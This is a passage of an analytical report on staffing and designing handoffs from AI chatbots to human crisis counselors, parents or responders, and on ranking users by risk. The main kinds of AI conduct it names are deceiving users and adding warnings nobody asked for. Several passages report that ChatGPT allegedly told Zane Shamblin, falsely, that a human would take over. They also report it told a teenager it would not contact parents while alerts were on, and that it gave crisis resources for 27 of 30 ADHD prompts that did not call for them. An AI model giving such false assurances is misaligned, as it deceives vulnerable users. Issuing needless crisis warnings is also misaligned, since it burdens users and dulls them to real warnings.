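Surges are harder to plan for than daily peaks, which are predictable, and a very large service is less prepared for them than its size suggests. Random variation grows with the square root of the load, whereas a forecasting error grows in proportion to it. If a forecast for the 1.8 million users is 5% too low, the load rises by 268 counselors, far more than the buffer of 73 can cover. Gans and colleagues warn that efficient call centers are especially exposed to such errors, and found surprisingly little research on how much extra staff to keep for them.

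De Boer and colleagues examined how several kinds of news events, including suicides in the Netherlands and abroad and political news about suicide, affected the number of contacts to the Dutch helpline 113. To their surprise, most events had no effect or raised the number for only a day or two. A few had a large effect, but nobody could predict which.

At ChatGPT's scale, if contacts rose by 10% for 24 hours, a service with 5,430 counselors on shift would lose about 22,000 of the people contacting it. Keeping enough staff for such a day all year would take another 3,600 full-time counselors. New counselors hired after the surge began would not be ready until weeks after it ended. Overtime and a reserve of former counselors would be more practical.

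A change to a chatbot company's own software could affect staffing far more than most news stories do. In the table above, a fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% nearly triples the staff needed.

A surge affects human review differently because flagged conversations stay in the queue, whereas callers can hang up. Suppose that 559 reviewers, including a buffer of 23, are on shift to handle 1.8 million three-minute reviews a week. After a day with 10% more flags, they have a backlog of about 14,500 conversations. A newly flagged conversation then waits 78 minutes, longer than the hour within which OpenAI aims to notify parents. Once volume returns to normal, the reviewers need another 31 hours to clear the backlog.

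### One pool or many

All of these calculations assume that any free counselor can take any contact. In practice, a counselor needs to speak the user's language, and a service that uses only licensed clinicians may need one licensed where the user lives. American states license therapists separately, though agreements between states let some practice in other states. Each restriction divides the counselors into smaller pools, which lose much of the advantage of size.

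Dividing a service into equal pools multiplies the total buffer by the square root of the number of pools. American crisis counseling is already divided among many centers. Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, surveyed all 206 centers in the 988 network. If 206 separate centers of equal size shared the load of 5,357, their combined buffer would be about 1,050 people on shift instead of 73, and the average wait would rise from under six seconds to about 80 seconds. The larger buffer would take about 7,000 full-time counselors, a fifth as many as the conversations themselves would need. Queue design therefore matters more than the single-pool calculation suggests, though the conversations would still need most of the staff.

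988's national backup recovers part of the loss. A chatbot company could do better by sending each user directly to any suitable counselor who was free. Where the rules allowed it, counselors working a daytime shift in Manila could answer Americans at three in the morning. That would ease the shortage of people willing to work at night and smooth the evening peaks, because they reach different countries at different times.

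The worst case is an uncommon language in the middle of the night. If two people an hour ask for a counselor in that language, the offered load is one. With two counselors on shift, the average wait is ten minutes. With three, it is about 80 seconds, but each counselor is busy only a third of the time. Covering a hundred such languages this way would take 300 counselors, while 110 who each spoke all the languages could handle the same conversations with shorter waits.

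Machine translation might let the same counselors handle typed conversations in different languages, if it were good enough to trust with a remark about suicide. Telephone calls would be harder. In the Arabic helpline study, dialect, crying, broken speech and overlapping voices made callers from the Levant difficult to transcribe. A service that can't rely on software to transcribe those calls has to keep Arabic speakers on shift at night, even when few people call.

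## Ways to pass a user to a person, and how long they take

A caller to 988 usually waits about half a minute, and OpenAI aims to alert the parent of a teenager in danger within an hour. These times are hard to compare because the 988 wait starts only when the person calls, while OpenAI's hour ends when it sends the alert, even if the parent is asleep. For Ruth, the bookkeeper who has just written that she does not expect to be alive next week, the delay that matters is the time from that message until somebody is talking with her.

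A chatbot company could show a user a helpline, connect them directly to a counselor, or let a counselor take over the chat. It could also alert someone the user knows, arrange a call from a clinician, or send emergency responders. These six designs take very different amounts of staff time and tend to fail at different points.

### A helpline in the chat window

ThroughLine supplies the helplines in both Claude and ChatGPT. When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, a small message appears, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", with a local helpline that the user can contact in one click. The user's words or a web page they open in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can trigger the message.

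The click makes it easier to reach the helpline, but OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with crisis lines, and counselors cannot see a user's account. This is still a referral, and Ruth would have to explain everything again.

A referral takes no staff time at the chatbot company, because the crisis line's counselors talk to the user. At 30 minutes of counselor time per contact, the average per flagged user is 1.5 minutes if 5% make contact and six minutes if 20% do. Ruth will probably reach someone quickly if she calls, but she may wait more than ten minutes if she texts in a month when responses are slow.

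Handoffs usually fail because the user never makes contact, but sometimes the chatbot also fails to mention a helpline. For the October 2026 assessment in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent the same prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. Among replies to those about suicide and self-harm, the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Across all the mental health topics, the share of replies that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The teen version may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

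The testers also found the opposite error. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them. Users who see a helpline message that often may stop reading it before they need it.

### Connecting the user directly

A button that dials 988 saves Ruth from typing the number, and a warm transfer would also save her from explaining her situation again. With her permission, the chatbot would write a short summary for the counselor, find one who was free and keep talking with her until the counselor joined.

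If the summary takes the counselor one minute to read and saves five minutes of explanation, each contact takes 26 minutes instead of 30. For 90,000 contacts a week, which is 5% of the 1.8 million users who may show signs of suicidal intent, this saves the work of 240 full-time counselors who each spend 25 hours a week on contacts. A wrong summary would waste some of that time, and Ruth would have to correct a stranger's false impression of her at a very bad moment. She should therefore see the summary before the chatbot sends it.

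OpenAI does not share conversations with crisis lines, and it would have to change that practice, at least for users who agreed. Crisis centers would also have to accept the summaries and be open when users needed help. Some local text and chat services close for part of the day.

In a takeover, the counselor types in the window Ruth already has open. Ruth doesn't have to make a call or switch to another service, so fewer people should drop out before reaching a counselor. The Dutch helpline 113 does something similar when a triage worker passes a chat to a counselor.

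The counselor would need to know what Ruth had already written. If she and the chatbot exchanged 6,000 words in eighty minutes, a counselor reading 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes to catch up, almost as long as the counseling. The counselor would have to rely on a summary and the last few messages.

Ruth would also need to know exactly when a person joined and left the conversation. ChatGPT allegedly told Zane Shamblin, falsely, that a human would take over. If humans sometimes did take over, users would have more reason to believe such a promise.

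A company could offer the takeover or make it automatic. On the assumptions above, an offer that 5% of users accept takes an average of 1.3 minutes of counselor time per flagged user, while an automatic takeover takes 26 minutes. An automatic takeover would also surprise people who chose a chatbot because they did not want to burden anyone, and some of them would close the window.

### Alerts to a parent or friend

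OpenAI's alerts go to someone who already knows the user. For teenagers, a parent and child must first link their accounts. Either can end the link at any time, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. When software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained reviewers read the conversation. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI sends the parent an email, text message or push notification that names the kind of danger but doesn't quote the chat. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring".

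When OpenAI launched these parental alerts in September 2025, it accepted that some would be false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It has since added alerts about disordered eating, and Meta announced its own parental alert in July 2026.

Adults can use Trusted Contact, which differs in ways that affect consent. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that the user invites one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A reviewer can read the conversation only after that message, which protects users who object to strangers reading their chats in secret. A user who has seen no such message can assume that no reviewer is reading the chat for this purpose.

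ChatGPT also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests how to begin. This may be the most useful step in the first few minutes because it doesn't depend on a reviewer. OpenAI tries to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewer confirms the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in and telling them they are not responsible for keeping the user safe or acting as a counselor.

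If each review takes three minutes, as assumed earlier for staffing, this design takes little paid time. The friend is unpaid and could spend a whole night helping.

Suppose Ruth has named her sister as the person to alert. She sends her last message at 11 p.m., a reviewer reads it at 11:50, and the alert reaches her sister's phone a minute later. The phone is on silent, so her sister doesn't read the alert until 6:30 a.m. Ruth has waited seven and a half hours, even though OpenAI met its target. A phone call would have been more likely to wake her sister.

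### Who has a contact to alert

An alert can go out only if a teenager has a linked parent or an adult has a contact who accepted. OpenAI told Engadget that it currently alerts only linked parents about teenagers, but did not say what it would do after flagging an unlinked account for harmful prompts about eating disorders.

This limit reduces the reviewers' work and the number of people they can help by the same proportion. If 5% of the 1.8 million users had a contact, reviewers would read 90,000 conversations a week instead of 1.8 million. At three minutes each, that would take 180 full-time reviewers instead of 3,600. The other 1.71 million people would get no such review, however serious their messages were.

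Jennifer Lockman's doubts about who will sign up suggest that coverage could be even lower among those who need it most. If 5% of all users but only 2% of those at risk had a contact, the alerts could cover just 36,000 of the 1.8 million.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about the feature. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature was not yet available by voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone with suicidal thoughts.

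By then it may be too late to help, because Ruth would have to open her settings, invite someone and hope they accepted the same evening. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the steps and found them quite simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Requiring teenagers' accounts to be linked to a parent's would send alerts to more parents, including some who are part of the danger. For example, Amara, a fictional 14-year-old in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, lives with an abusive father. An adult in her position could choose an aunt or a friend to receive alerts, but a teenager's alerts go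 to the one parent or guardian linked to the account.

### How long the alerts took in tests

Common Sense Media first tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in November 2025. Its testers sent explicit messages about suicide and self-harm and waited for a warning to reach the parent's account. Robbie Torney told Engadget that the warnings took from 24 hours to more than 48, and that some never came.

The group's Youth AI Safety Institute ran two larger tests in 2026. One used newly created accounts and produced no alerts. In that test, testers played four invented teenagers, two in danger of suicide or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures.

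The other test lasted weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account. Psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, including 251 serious ones. Those prompts produced the two alerts that news reports mentioned, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both came within an hour of testing on those topics.

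OpenAI attributed the missing alerts to a setup period of about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. A representative quoted by Tech Times UK said the company uses that time to check the parent's identity, and that the wait happens only once, not before each alert. The representative asked people to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent, "or even worse, a bad actor".

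That is a good reason for a delay, and it may explain some of the missing alerts. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many were in each group. Without those counts, we can't tell whether OpenAI's explanation covers most of the missing alerts or very few.

The tests also don't prove the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history, because the accounts that triggered alerts were also on paid plans and had been open for weeks. Reviewers may also have found those accounts unconvincing, since few teenagers bring up a dozen mental health conditions in a few weeks. A better test would use several accounts of the same age and type, all linked for at least a day, and change only their history.

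The two alerts after the launch came faster than any in the earlier rounds, when the quickest took three hours. But two alerts are too few to establish a typical delay, and many serious prompts produced no alert. The two alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent who received one on Thursday afternoon would have had trouble telling whether it concerned something the teenager wrote that day or on Monday.

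Mental health apps designed for teenagers have been quicker. The institute reports that when testers made the same kind of explicit disclosure to these apps, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. The apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their makers probably expect a larger share of those users to be in distress. Their speed shows that it is technically possible to respond in less than an hour, but not how many reviewers ChatGPT would need to match it.

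### A call from a clinician

When OpenAI raised the idea of a network of licensed professionals in August 2025, it warned that this would take time. The network does not appear to exist. OpenAI's February 2026 mental health update covered parental alerts and the coming Trusted Contact feature but did not mention a therapist network. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's next large health product, which connects users' medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. OpenAI does have a Global Physicians Network of more than 260 doctors in 60 countries who advise the company on its products, but the name could easily mislead a user looking for help.

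Some therapy companies have added a chatbot to a service that already employs or contracts with clinicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes an AI agent from Talkspace, an online therapy company with 6,000 licensed professionals, that can escalate a case when it detects risk. Grow Therapy (2026) launched an AI coach that its clients can use between sessions, with safety features that licensed clinicians developed and monitor. A client of such a service may already have a therapist who knows their history, whereas the person calling a ChatGPT user in crisis would usually be a stranger.

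If each of Talkspace's 6,000 professionals set aside five hours a week for flagged ChatGPT users and spent an hour with each user, they could speak with 30,000 people a week, or less than 2% of the 1.8 million.

An appointment suits some people better than a crisis line does. Sophie Rottenberg named a date weeks in advance, so a clinician who called within a few days would have had time to work with her. Even Ruth, who wrote about next week, might still benefit from a call the next morning. That call would be too late for someone who plans to act tonight. Appointments also fail when people don't answer the phone. Each missed call takes up more of the clinician's time and leaves the clinician unsure whether the person is in danger or just busy.

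### Sending emergency responders

In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but it planned to give users one-click access to emergency services. A month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for instance if a life was in imminent danger and the company could not reach a parent. OpenAI now tells parents to call the local emergency number themselves if they believe their child may be in immediate danger.

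Facebook went further by working with first responders. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that the company had helped them reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. If reviewers of ChatGPT conversations sent responders to 1% of the 1.8 million users, the responders would make 18,000 visits a week.

Each visit would take far more staff time than a review. Suppose that two responders each spend an hour on a visit, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes looking for an address and briefing the dispatcher. If every flag gets a three-minute review and 1% lead to a visit, the average is only 4.4 minutes of staff time per flagged user, but most of these users get no help beyond the chatbot's reply.

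An ambulance can arrive within minutes if the dispatcher knows where to send it. A crisis counselor can ask the user where they are, but a chatbot company may have only an email address, an outdated billing address, or a rough location from the user's internet connection.

The counselor can also ask for cooperation, and usually gets it. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined counselors' reports on 491 callers to the service that later became 988. Counselors involved the caller in keeping safe in about three quarters of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. The counselors were describing their own work, so they may have overstated the cooperation. Still, a reviewer who only reads the conversation cannot seek the user's cooperation, so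 a company that sent responders to flagged users before a counselor had talked to them would probably force help on people whom a counselor could have persuaded to accept it.

### How long a crisis lasts

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how long people are in acute danger. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients who came to a university psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said they made the attempt ten minutes or less after their first thought of suicide in that episode.

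*Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001) measured a later part of the process, the time between the decision and the attempt. It studied 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter reported less than five minutes, and roughly 70% reported an hour or less.

If all of those people had written to ChatGPT at the moment they decided, an alert sent an hour later would have come too late for about 70% of them. A counselor connected within a minute could have reached nearly everyone who accepted the connection, and the chatbot's own reply would have come even sooner.

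These numbers probably make slow handoffs look worse than they are. Both studies relied on survivors' memories, and people who die may have planned for longer. In the study by Deisenhammer and colleagues, patients whose crisis had lasted longer also had stronger suicidal intent. The patients also described only one episode, and many people who reach a sudden decision have had suicidal thoughts on and off for months or years.

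A chatbot may learn about those earlier thoughts. Adam Raine's messages triggered flags for months, and Sophie named a date long before she died. An alert that takes a day would be useless in the last ten minutes but could have been useful at almost any point in those months. How fast a handoff must be therefore depends on which message triggers it. An appointment or an alert to a parent can follow an early sign, but only an immediate reply or a direct connection to a counselor is fast enough for a person who is about to act.

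### How many people accept the offer

A fast connection to a person helps only the users who accept it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomized trial on Koko, a peer support app, with users whose posts had been flagged by software as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested.

The trial then tested whether the app could improve on that by giving some users a short automated exchange that addressed their reasons for not seeking help. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, those who had received the exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The true effect could be smaller, because the answers were self-reported and only 41.3% of participants responded. People who had ignored the suggestion may have been less willing to reply.

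If 5% of flagged users normally contacted a helpline, a relative increase of 23% would raise that share to about 6.2%. At ChatGPT's scale, that would mean another 21,000 people a week, and crisis lines would need about 400 more full-time counselors to answer them.

The Koko result fits the reluctance that Ajmani and colleagues found among people who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. It also suggests a simple step the chatbot could add before offering Ruth a number, which is to ask what would make it hard for her to call. If she said she could not bear to speak aloud with her family asleep next door, it could suggest a text line.

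OpenAI could count how many users click its helpline message and, with the cooperation of crisis lines, how many go on to reach a counselor. Those two numbers would be more useful for planning than any trial on a smaller app. They would also show whether people drop out before clicking, which means the chatbot needs a better way to offer the helpline, or after clicking, which means the crisis lines need more staff.

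### Whether people stop confiding

Research on therapy supports Stacey Freedenthal's view that people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they tell someone. In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame and embarrassment came second.

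Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or they had some control over it. Trusted Contact gives users some of that control. They choose who is contacted, they learn of a possible alert before anyone reads the chat, and the alert goes to a friend instead of the police.

Everyone in the study had already hidden suicidal thoughts, so it can't show what share of all suicidal clients would hide them. People may also fear a chatbot company less than a therapist, who can start the process of committing them to a hospital, or they may fear it more because they don't know who is reading their messages.

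Alerts could lose much of their benefit if they deter even a moderate share of suicidal people from confiding in a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people would confide in a chatbot that kept everything private, and an alert system detects 80% of those who do confide. If alerts deter nobody, the system detects 800 people. If they deter 30%, it detects 560, and the 300 who stopped confiding also lose the chatbot's supportive replies and referrals.

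OpenAI could look for this effect by comparing how often the same users mention suicidal thoughts before and after they link a parent or add a contact. A gradual launch would be better, with some regions or randomly chosen accounts getting the feature later. Golin suggested something similar to Engadget, saying that companies should first try such alerts with a smaller group and check whether the flags are accurate and whether teenagers end up better off.

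Honesty about alerts matters too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw ChatGPT tell a teenager that it would not contact parents, on an account with parental alerts turned on. This may have been literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send alerts, but a teenager probably wouldn't make that distinction. A teenager who confided because of that promise and then saw a parent get an alert might never confide in a chatbot again, and might tell friends not to either.

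### The six designs compared

The staff times in the table are averages per flagged user. Where users have to accept the offer, the lower figure is based on an assumed 5% accepting and the higher one on 20%. A conversation takes 30 minutes of a counselor's time, or 26 with a good summary. An appointment takes 55 minutes, including scheduling and retrying missed calls. The figures for alerts and emergency responders use the three-minute review and the 1% visit rate assumed above.

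A company can combine designs. The chatbot can offer to connect Ruth to a counselor, which is faster, while a reviewer decides whether to alert her sister.

| Design | What happens | Staff time per flagged user | Delay before a person responds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed helpline | The chatbot shows a number or link, and the user makes contact | 1.5 to 6 minutes, all at the crisis line | About half a minute for most 988 calls, sometimes over ten minutes for texts | The user never makes contact |
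| Warm transfer | The chatbot connects the user to a counselor and passes on a summary | 1.3 to 5.2 minutes | Seconds to minutes if a counselor is free | No counselor is free, or the summary is wrong |
| Counselor takes over the chat | A counselor types in the same window | 1.3 to 5.2 minutes if offered, 26 if automatic | Seconds to minutes if a counselor is free | The user leaves, or can't tell who is replying |
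| Human review, then an alert | A reviewer reads the chat and notifies a parent or chosen contact | 3 minutes, only for accounts with a contact | OpenAI aims for under an hour; in tests, alerts took from under an hour to three days or never came | The user has no contact, or the contact doesn't see the alert |
| Scheduled call from a clinician | A clinician phones at an agreed time | 2.8 to 11 minutes | Hours to days | The danger peaks before the call, or nobody picks up |
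| Emergency responders | A reviewer asks the police or an ambulance to visit | 4.4 minutes | Minutes after dispatch, plus the time to review the chat and find an address | Responders can't find the user, or force help on someone who might have accepted it willingly |

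## Which users should be answered first

In emergency departments, a nurse briefly assesses each new patient and decides who needs treatment at once and who can wait. *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, lists what triage staff should establish about someone who has self-harmed: how urgent the injury is, how distressed the person is, whether there is immediate concern about their safety and whether they will accept care.

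Crisis counselors ask similar questions. *Text Psychometrics* reports that counselors at Crisis Text Line ask first about suicidal thoughts, then about a plan, then about access to means, and then about whether the person might act within 48 hours. A counselor who decides the risk is high brings in a supervisor, who may call emergency services if the danger is immediate and the texter can't agree on a way to stay safe.

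This kind of triage works only once a counselor is free to ask the questions. When a thousand users are waiting, they have to be ranked before anyone has spoken to them.

### Crisis Text Line's queue

In 2013, Crisis Text Line's first year, counselors had to read the waiting messages to choose whom to answer first, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* (2016). Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes the first automatic system, a list of 50 words that staff chose mostly by instinct. Anyone who used one of these words in their opening messages went to the top of the queue. The software flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, because they had used the word, and missed people who described what they were about to do without using a listed word.

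By July 2017 a statistical model had replaced the list. It still used only the opening messages, but it was trained on surveys in which counselors record, after each conversation, whether the texter was at high risk. The model used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. If 2% of all texters are at high risk, but 10% of those who use a certain phrase are, the ratio is five, so the phrase counts as a strong sign of risk.

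On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was right 90.2% of the time. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. The 90.2% means little on its own, because if 5% of texters were at imminent risk, software that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time. The drop in misses matters more, but it was modest. If the word list had missed 30 of every 100 urgent texters, the model would have missed 26.

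A later version combined several neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and that the service could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The 86% measures agreement with counselors' labels, not with what texters did afterward. In Caring Magazine, the service said that high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average during a fourfold surge after an election.

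Such a ranking can be coarse. *FAIIR* (2024) describes a youth text service that uses Crisis Text Line's algorithm, which raises a user's priority if their first message contains any of 56 English or 73 French words. About 13% of conversations fell into the high class, 87% into the medium class and almost none into the low class. If 13% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal intent each week belonged in the high class, there would be 234,000 of them. Talking with each for half an hour would take about 4,700 full-time counselors, compared with 36,000 for all 1.8 million.

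Other organizations also adopted automatic detection. Neville describes the Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ+ young people in crisis, as one of the services that have worked with technology companies to build AI into their hotlines. From 2017, Facebook used software to find posts that suggested someone was suicidal and to help reviewers decide which to read first. Mark Zuckerberg's figure of about 3,500 people reached by first responders in a year suggests that this can work on a large platform, but it doesn't show how many urgent posts the software missed or ranked too low.

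Ranking helps most where people would otherwise wait for hours. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a system, Crisis Message Detector 1, that picked out concerning messages from patients and cut waits from ten hours to under ten minutes.

### What ranking does to waiting times

Suppose 100 counselors spend half an hour on each contact, so together they can handle 200 an hour. Each hour 190 people arrive, 20 of them in urgent danger. If counselors answer them in order of arrival, everyone waits three minutes on average.

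Now the service moves urgent users to the front, without interrupting conversations that have already begun. If both groups need equally long conversations and nobody leaves the queue, the average waits are:

urgent wait = chance of waiting × (handle time ÷ N) ÷ (1 − U)

others' wait = urgent wait ÷ (1 − T)

N is again the number of counselors, U is the share of their capacity that urgent users take up, and T is the share that all users take up. U is 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1, and T is 190 ÷ 200, or 0.95. The Erlang C formula gives a chance of waiting of about one half. Handle time divided by N is 18 seconds, which is how often a counselor becomes free when all 100 are busy. Urgent users therefore wait 0.5 × 18 ÷ 0.9, or about 10 seconds. The others wait 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 seconds (about 3.3 minutes).

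Ranking cuts almost three minutes from each urgent user's wait and adds 20 seconds to everyone else's, which seems a very good tradeoff. It can't shorten the average wait, which is still three minutes across all 190 people. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Crisis Text Line's less urgent texters also waited less after ranking began, so something other than the new order must have shortened their waits. Counselors may have saved time because they no longer had to read the whole queue.

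If 300 people arrive each hour, every counselor is always busy. Urgent users wait 20 seconds (18 ÷ 0.9). The other 280 users compete for the remaining 180 places, so about 36% of them leave without an answer. Without ranking, a third of all users would leave, including six or seven of the 20 urgent users each hour.

If the software ranks an urgent user too low, that person waits like everyone else. At 190 arrivals an hour, the wait is 3.3 minutes instead of 10 seconds, only slightly longer than with no ranking. At 300 arrivals an hour, the person has a 36% chance of never reaching a counselor, whereas a correctly ranked urgent user waits 20 seconds.

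Even an imperfect ranking helps urgent users as a group. If the software recognizes 86% of them, it ranks about three of the 20 too low each hour, and one of those three leaves before a counselor answers. If counselors answered in order of arrival, six or seven of the 20 would leave.

A service can limit the harm to people it ranks too low. It could move anyone who has waited ten minutes to the front, as long as it had enough counselors that most users didn't wait that long. It could also keep assessing users' messages while they wait. Crisis Text Line wanted its model to update the risk during a conversation, and a chatbot can do so because it can keep talking with the user until a counselor is free. If Ruth, the bookkeeper, first writes that she is exhausted and ten minutes later that she has a plan for tonight, she should move up at once.

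False alarms do less harm than misses, unless the software raises too many false alarms. Suppose it correctly marks all 20 urgent users but also marks half of the other 280 as urgent. The front group then has 160 people, who wait 90 seconds on average, and 71% of the remaining 140 never get an answer.

### How well language models rank

There could realistically be that many false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each case called for one of four responses: routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate help. The chatbots gave 5.5% of the emergencies too low a priority, always by choosing 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors, 763 gave a case too high a priority. They called for immediate help in nearly half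 of the cases that could have waited a day or two.

Sorting users by the chatbots' own labels would fill the front of a queue with people who could safely wait. But the chatbots put the cases in roughly the right order, and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted those lines for each chatbot and applied them to newly worded messages about the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Order matters more than labels in a queue, so a company should rank users by a finely graded score and have counselors work down the list as far as staffing allows.

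The chatbots' stated confidence did not help reveal mistakes. They reported high confidence in about 96% of their answers, including every emergency they ranked too low. In those cases, they often identified severe deterioration but selected the slower response because the person had expressed no active suicidal intent.

Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. Among the fifty who rated the same cases, any two agreed only 63% of the time on average. The messages were also unusually informative, with a median of 564 words and every fact needed for the decision, while a real user may write one line.

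An earlier comparison suggests that software and clinicians make different mistakes. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk assessment*, cite a study in which GPT-4 predicted suicide plans with 62% sensitivity and 60% precision, compared with 53% and 70% for clinicians. The model's balance of errors may be preferable for ordering a queue, because a miss does more harm there than a false alarm.

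### The case against risk scores

Many suicide researchers distrust any ranking by risk. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most classified people well overall, but at most 1% of the people they marked as likely to die by suicide did so. Precision is low because the outcome is rare, as is also the case with chatbot flags.

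Machine learning has not solved the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies and found a precision of 6% to 17% for suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate to decide who gets priority for treatment. They would rather give every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs and effective follow-up care.

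NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools, or labels such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extends this advice to all mental health practitioners. It points out that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated at low or no risk at their last contact.

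The 80% figure is a good reason never to send someone away because of a low score. It is weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative, because most patients probably get low scores. If 95% of patients were rated at low or no risk and accounted for 80% of the deaths, the remaining 5% would have died at nearly five times the rate of the lower-rated patients.

Supporters of triage reply that a counselor choosing between two waiting people needs to know who is in more danger now, not which of them will die by suicide this year. NICE itself allows for this, since it tells triage staff to look for immediate concerns about safety and makes referral a priority for people whose suicidal intent is increasing. Hart, Lignou and Fazel, in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*, add that when a service can't treat everyone, it will turn some people away whatever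 method it uses. They think a risk tool should be judged by whether its selections are worse than those clinicians make without one.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, likewise object to judging models by precision alone. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits Using Electronic Health Records* shows why. Only 0.26% of mental health patients with scores in the top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, but visits in that top 5% accounted for 48% of the suicides that followed, nearly ten times what a random 5% would have included. A service with time for only one patient in twenty would therefore choose those patients much better by using the scores.

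Precision is better over a shorter period in a high-risk group. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and electronic health records* followed emergency department patients and ranked them by a combination of measures. Of the top quarter, 30.7% attempted suicide within a month, making up 64.8% of all the patients who did. Those figures imply that about 12% of all the patients made an attempt, and about 6% of those outside the top quarter.

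But a month is a long window when the choice of whom to answer first has to be made within seconds. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing present danger, using 3,309 chats from an Israeli hotline, all with people at some risk of suicide. In 312 of these, volunteers and their supervisors had judged the danger so immediate that they contacted the police or child protection services. A model that counted phrases linked to psychological risk factors found 49% of the urgent chats, and 47% of the chats it flagged were urgent. If the test chats had the same mix, the model flagged about a tenth of them and was roughly five times better than chance at finding urgent ones. But about half of the urgent chats would still wait with everyone else's.

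The model learned to predict a decision to call for help, not a suicide attempt, so its results can't prove that ranking saves lives. A stronger test would compare what happens to similar users with and without ranking.

The evidence so far supports using a score to choose whom to answer next, but not to decide who gets no help. In an overloaded service, the first can have the same effect as the second. At 300 arrivals an hour, a low-ranked user has a 36% chance of getting no answer, which is close to the denial of care that NICE wants to prevent. A company that ranks users therefore also needs enough counselors to reach the lowest-ranked ones, or at least a chatbot that keeps supporting the people they don't reach.

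### Choosing a rule

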